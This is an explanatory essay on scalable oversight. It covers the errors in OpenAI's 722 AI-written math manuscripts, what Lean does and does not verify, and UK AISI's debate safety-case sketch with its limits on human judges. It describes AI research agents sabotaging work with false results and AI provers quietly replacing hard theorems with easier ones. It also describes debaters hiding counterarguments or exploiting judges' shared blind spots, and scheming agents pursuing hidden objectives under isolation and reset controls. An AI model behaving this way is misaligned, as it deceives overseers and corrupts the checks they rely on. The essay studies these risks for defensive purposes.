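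One day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised fourteen others, some to repair a proof or correct a claim. It's unclear who noticed the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

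By the end of November, it was still unclear how many of the results had been confirmed by outside mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of them to be correct or fixable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that taking part did not mean it had validated anything.

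Even leading specialists could judge only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof. Even at one a week, a mathematician would take more than four years to check them all, and no one specializes in all the fields they cover.

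Some of the manuscripts were also very hard to read. The mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who couldn't understand a paper on a problem that had long interested him. He said he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had asked him to review it. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* adds that Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the most striking results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That tells us little about the proof, since the model, like Lee's colleague, may have been unable to follow what it was reading.

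An expert who can't follow a proof is in much the same position as the layperson with Hsu's physics paper. A journal can reasonably reject a proof for that reason, but using the rejection as a training signal would penalise a correct proof as much as a false one. It might also teach the model to write more clearly, which would make later proofs easier to judge.

### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone has to translate both the theorem and its proof into a formal language. A small program at the core of Lean then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and results it has already accepted, so it would reject a calculation with a wrong sign. Checking is easy however hard the proof was to find, as with a completed sudoku. The program requires no knowledge of number theory, and it checks every step equally strictly, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

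When a proof is written in a formal language, a program can do most of the judging, but a person must still decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For instance, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 101 and 103. Someone might translate this as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, such that p − q is at most 2." Any two different primes greater than N meet that condition if p is the smaller one, because p − q is then negative.

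The statement looks right, but when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0 by convention. So 101 − 1,009 counts as 0, which is at most 2, and any two primes meet the condition if the smaller comes first. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but the proof would show only the long-known fact that there are infinitely many primes.

A number theorist who had never used Lean might miss this mistake, while a student who knew the convention could catch it. In other cases the formal statement relies on definitions that only specialists understand, so checking the translation takes both a specialist and some knowledge of Lean. The expert is still necessary but has far less to read. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document. Each came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check, according to noze's *Ten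 mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A person checking the translation has to read the formal statement and any new definitions it relies on, but not the proof.

A Lean file can also mislead in less subtle ways. An author can mark a missing step with "sorry", in which case Lean issues a warning but processes the rest, or add an assumption as a new axiom. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that many newcomers may not know the pitfalls of trusting an AI-written proof just because Lean processes it without an error. The post recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using other programs to verify that the finished proofs match them, so that an AI system can't quietly replace a hard theorem with an easier one while it works on the proof.

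Mathematicians may still want to examine a result that has passed these checks. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to Mediafax, the proof took its agents about 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the solution, said the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof still needed examination. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes.

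### Small checks or more expertise

These cases suggest that experts become the weak judges as models improve, and that breaking the work into small checks then helps them more than additional expertise would. The first claim fits mathematics fairly well, since specialists are now trying to judge proofs of results they hadn't been able to prove themselves, and some can't follow the arguments. It fits the 2024 code reviews less well, because the experts were weaker than the critic but perhaps not weaker than the model that wrote the code. It doesn't fit the study by Kirgis and colleagues at all, because the experts easily saw what was wrong with the agents' research.

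Automatic scoring may explain the difference between mathematics and machine-learning research. Kirgis and colleagues list several tests in which agents beat skilled people at improving a fixed measure that a program could score, such as how quickly a small language model trains. Developers can train a model on an automatic verdict millions of times without paying an expert, so models may tend to overtake experts first in work where a program can do much of the judging. If so, the recent progress in mathematics makes the problem of expert judges look easier than it will be in other fields. Experts may have no tool like Lean to help them judge models that have overtaken them at deciding which research is worth doing.

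The claim about small checks is well supported when the question is whether something is correct. The same programmers wrote more thorough reviews when they had CriticGPT's comments, and Lean reduces checking a long proof to reading its statement. The withdrawn manuscripts are a less direct example. Someone had to find the wrong sign, but anyone who knew the field well enough to follow that line could then confirm it. Such help is much less useful for deciding whether an experiment was worth running. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers supplied a list of faults, but an expert still had to judge how much each one mattered.

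We also can't tell from these cases how much expertise matters when a judge has good help. McAleese and colleagues compared programmers with and without a critic, but didn't include non-programmers. Kirgis and colleagues used only people who had worked on the exact question. The human debate trials described earlier, on physics puzzles and hidden stories, didn't compare specialists with laypeople as judges of the same debates.

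Code with inserted bugs would suit such a comparison because the experimenter knows where the bugs are. Professional programmers and people who had taken one programming course could each review the same programs, half of the time with a critic. If the beginners with a critic did nearly as well as the professionals with one, a shortage of experts would matter much less than the objection assumes. If the professionals gained more from the critic, using its help well would itself depend on expertise. In the experiment with two model judges of different ability, the weaker judge with a critic did nearly as well as the stronger judge with one, but even the weaker judge could program well. A person who had taken only one course might not know which of the critic's claims to check.

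## A safety case that asks for good human judges

Even when experts can check only part of an AI system's work, someone has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Safety-critical industries often base such decisions on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched one for a system trained through debate. Much of the sketch relies on research that hasn't been done yet, and they don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. The sketch is still useful here because it describes what the human judges would have to be like.

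*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI have drifted away from the engineering practice they borrow from. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to use one to justify a system that already exists. This criticism has some force when applied to debate, since a developer would want to know how reliable the judges are before training a model on their verdicts.

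### A researcher in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Buhl and colleagues consider the danger of sabotage, for example through false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and get back something like a research paper that would have taken a person a week or two. They then reset the datacentre, which makes it harder for the agent to carry out a plan over several runs. A second copy of the system discusses research with the developers but can't run code.

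The agent answers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. For example, it could work out how to make a model forget a dangerous skill, but it wouldn't decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional biases to matter less on these questions. They also assume the system is only slightly superhuman.

According to UK AISI's summary, the sketch combines debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Debate is supposed to reward the agent for correct answers. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would win. If a debater never tries a strong counterargument, in order to keep it hidden from people, training can't reinforce that counterargument. Nobody yet knows how to get such a guarantee, and one commenter on the summary thought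 a complete solution would be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

Training continues while the agent is in use, so that it keeps the same incentive to be right. The agent will still make some mistakes. Because Buhl and colleagues can't tell what those mistakes would be, they assume that each one does as much harm as possible. The developer then has to show that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with in one run.

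### How often the judges may be wrong

Buhl and colleagues require the judges' systematic error to stay below some limit, but they don't say that the judges must be experts. They give no figure for the limit and list choosing one as an open problem. People can't judge every action the agent takes, so a model trained to imitate human judges does most of the judging. The requirement therefore has two parts. The people must not make systematic errors too often, and the model must not systematically misrepresent their judgments.

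They worry less about random errors, which should average out over training. Majority voting shows how these differ from shared errors. Suppose judges assess 100 claims, and a shared false belief makes them all wrong about the same ten. On each of the other 90, each judge independently has a one in ten chance of making a mistake.

A single judge gets about 81 claims right. A majority of five gets about 89 right, because three of the five rarely slip on the same claim. A majority of 25 gets practically all of the 90 right, and no larger panel can get more than 90. Voting has removed the slips, but the panel is still wrong about the same ten claims, and its votes are now unanimous or nearly so on every claim.

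Replacing these judges with experts would help if the experts didn't share the false belief, but experts can share false beliefs of their own. Nearly all nineteenth-century physicists would have said that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and so would a panel of the best of them. Irving gives an example closer to the agent's work. Many organisations intend to rely on scalable oversight when AI systems do their safety research, and he thinks people are prone to optimism about any new safety scheme. Safety researchers may be especially prone to that mistake.

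Training can make the judges' shared mistakes matter more than their number suggests. If a debater learns which ten claims the judges get wrong, it can try to end every debate on one of them. Buhl and colleagues would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them. This would help catch a false paper that passed one debate by luck, but a paper that exploited a false belief all the judges shared could pass every debate.

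Researchers could test the judges in trial debates about mathematics, but good results there might not carry over to questions without proven answers. For those questions, Buhl and colleagues can only suggest checking that the verdicts look reasonable and show no known bias, which would miss unknown biases.

Some errors could get past even a perfect judge of the final claims. A debater might switch between two meanings of a word, as the liar did in the iceberg debate, and a judge who sees only one of the claims couldn't notice the switch. Cross-examination helps with this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine the two.

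### Planning for judges who are wrong

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Choosing experts as judges could help, but only as one way to reduce the error.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published the same month, Irving looks for a protocol that stays safe even when the judges have blind spots. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. As before, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it, but Bob may now also change the human answers to at most a fraction ε of questions however he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has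 an argument that would survive that many mistakes wherever they fell.

Suppose Alice claims that a test for deception works, and her whole argument depends on people's judgement that the test resembles real use. Bob can replace that judgement with its opposite and win. If Alice has several separate arguments, each sufficient on its own, Bob has to defeat them all, and he may not be allowed enough replacements to do so.

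The allowance may be too generous. If ε is 1% of all the questions people normally answer, questions about this test are probably a much smaller share, so Bob could replace every answer that matters. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, raised this difficulty with an example about whether computer programs ever stop running. Irving points out the opposite danger, that trained debaters might steer judges towards strange questions that nearly all fall within the 1% that people get wrong. We could measure ε on the questions that debates produce, but then we'd have to assume that people are reliable on questions the debaters had chosen.

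Dai also asked how anyone could find out what ε is when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving suggested that on some questions a team with more expertise and more time would give more accurate answers. Experts could then help estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong without judging the debates themselves, though this would miss any mistakes that the two groups share. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its research, then lowering it slightly. This would set the safety margin by how large ε can be while the research still progresses, and Irving admits that the approach "isn't amazing".

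The discussion under the UK AISI post contains a more modest idea for cases where AI systems discover a better theory that no person can assess. People who knew only Newton's physics would still know the range of speeds and energies at which they had tested it. A debater could point out that a question lies outside that range, and the judge could agree without understanding relativity. The system would then decline to answer, so experts could deal safely with some questions that are beyond them, but only by leaving those questions unanswered. Dai was not reassured, because in philosophy we know that our theories fail in some cases but can't say exactly where they hold.

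### Why buying time might be enough

The sketch covers only a slightly superhuman system in a restricted job. Someone who accepts the deployment claim, that a scheme abandons the premise of scalable oversight if it still needs experts in practice, could say that this merely postpones the problem. The best reply is that postponing it may be enough:

1. With help from debate, experts can supervise a system slightly more capable than they are.
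2. That system can do much of the research needed to make its successor safe and to supervise it.
3. With the system's help, people can supervise the successor, which is again only slightly more capable than the team supervising it.
4. By repeating this, people can reach systems far beyond any expert without ever having to supervise across a large gap.

On this argument, some questions will exceed every expert, but experts won't have to judge them unaided. Cotra's argument about sandwiching is that tools which work just below the level of the best humans should also work just above it, which supports this view for questions slightly beyond expert level.

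UK AISI defends a cautious version, in which an early system of roughly human ability might be safe enough, under careful conditions, to do essential research on aligning its more dangerous successors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a fuller plan, based on proposals by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. People first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and people hand over more of the research each time.

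Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes further and considers letting AI systems take over nearly all of this work, including strategic decisions. If people do this, the post recommends using systems only slightly more capable than safety research requires, because weaker systems should be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. The first systems to take over should probably be no more capable than the best human experts, though they might work more than 30 times as fast. People would still control the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the world.

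Under that plan, experts need to make one very good judgement about whether a system is ready to take over. The system doesn't have to be perfect, because a good enough one should notice some of its own faults and build a successor with fewer of them. The post calls the range of systems that are good enough to do this a "Basin of Good Deference". It states with fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but says that it could be very hard to reach and that a rushed handover would carry huge risks.

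### Mistakes that pass to the next generation

Three of the four people who wrote the debate sketch also wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which argues that the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. At each step, someone has to estimate how likely the next agent is to be safe. Researchers have to use indirect tests and decide how much those tests show, because they can't put a dangerous system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that the research will therefore contain errors that reviewers don't catch.

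Agents might make this worse. Training rewards them for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make. For example, one might put "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer can easily correct this, but might not think to look for it.

Several agents with the same training may also make the same mistake. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent is safe, and any one of them would be enough to establish this if it were right. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Even if each paper's stated uncertainty is accurate,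 a developer who assumes the errors are independent would be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence like this.

In most sciences, later results eventually expose such mistakes. Here the developer may learn of the mistake only after releasing an unsafe system, or after using it to assess the next one. Even a fairly reliable process becomes risky if people have to repeat it. If each handover has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is only about 60%. (Engels and colleagues' chains of oversight have the same weakness.)

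This calculation assumes that a mistake at one step is never corrected later. If Redwood Research is right about the basin, small faults shrink from one generation to the next, and only a bad start leads to failure. If agents pass on their faults or add to them, more steps mean more danger. This is probably the main disagreement between people who think postponement is enough and people who don't.

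There is little evidence on whether slightly weaker models can guide the training of stronger ones. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said "We just don't know." He expects a sharp change somewhere above human ability, when people can no longer understand what the models are doing, and all the present evidence comes from below that point. He also described a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racism when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Later models generalise better, but Irving doesn't think we should depend on that.

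Better judges would reduce the errors at each step. Bowkis and colleagues recommend selecting and training judges carefully and having them review one another's work in a structured way, but they expect that this won't be enough because human judgement has limits. They hope that breaking a hard question into easier ones will help more. Some of the easier questions will still need judgement, and experts may disagree about the answers.

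### Too few experts and too little time

The agent in the debate sketch could finish 14 papers a week if it ran around the clock. If each paper would have taken a person one or two weeks, the agent would be doing the work of 14 to 28 researchers. Experts took days to review each paper in the reviews that Kirgis and colleagues arranged, so one agent could keep several specialists busy, and a company would want to run many agents. Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more mistakes.

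The model that imitates human judges is meant to relieve this shortage, but people still have to supply the judgements it learns from and check that it imitates them well when debates turn to unfamiliar questions. Experts would probably be most useful doing this work on a sample of difficult cases, because a mistake in the imitation would affect every debate the model judges.

The time gained by postponing the problem could also be very short. A commenter on the UK AISI post doubted that there would be a stable period between AI capable enough to help and radically superhuman AI. One of the sketch's authors replied that such a period seemed more likely to them, but agreed that the claim about low stakes was the weakest part of the case. Redwood Research guesses that systems that start out well would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over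 competitors, perhaps a month. If those systems think 30 times as fast as people, they could do two and a half years' worth of thinking in that month, and human experts would have little chance to check the results.

The evidence from 2026 on how fast AI research will speed up is mixed. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded that year, points to rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and to new mathematical results, but says models still lack the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are also a reason to doubt that faster coding will lead to a sustained acceleration in research.

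Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years, but could take ten. He thought the right time to slow down was "now", or some time ago. He thought even a pause of a few months could help, because it would let developers use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which would be hard to do in a race.
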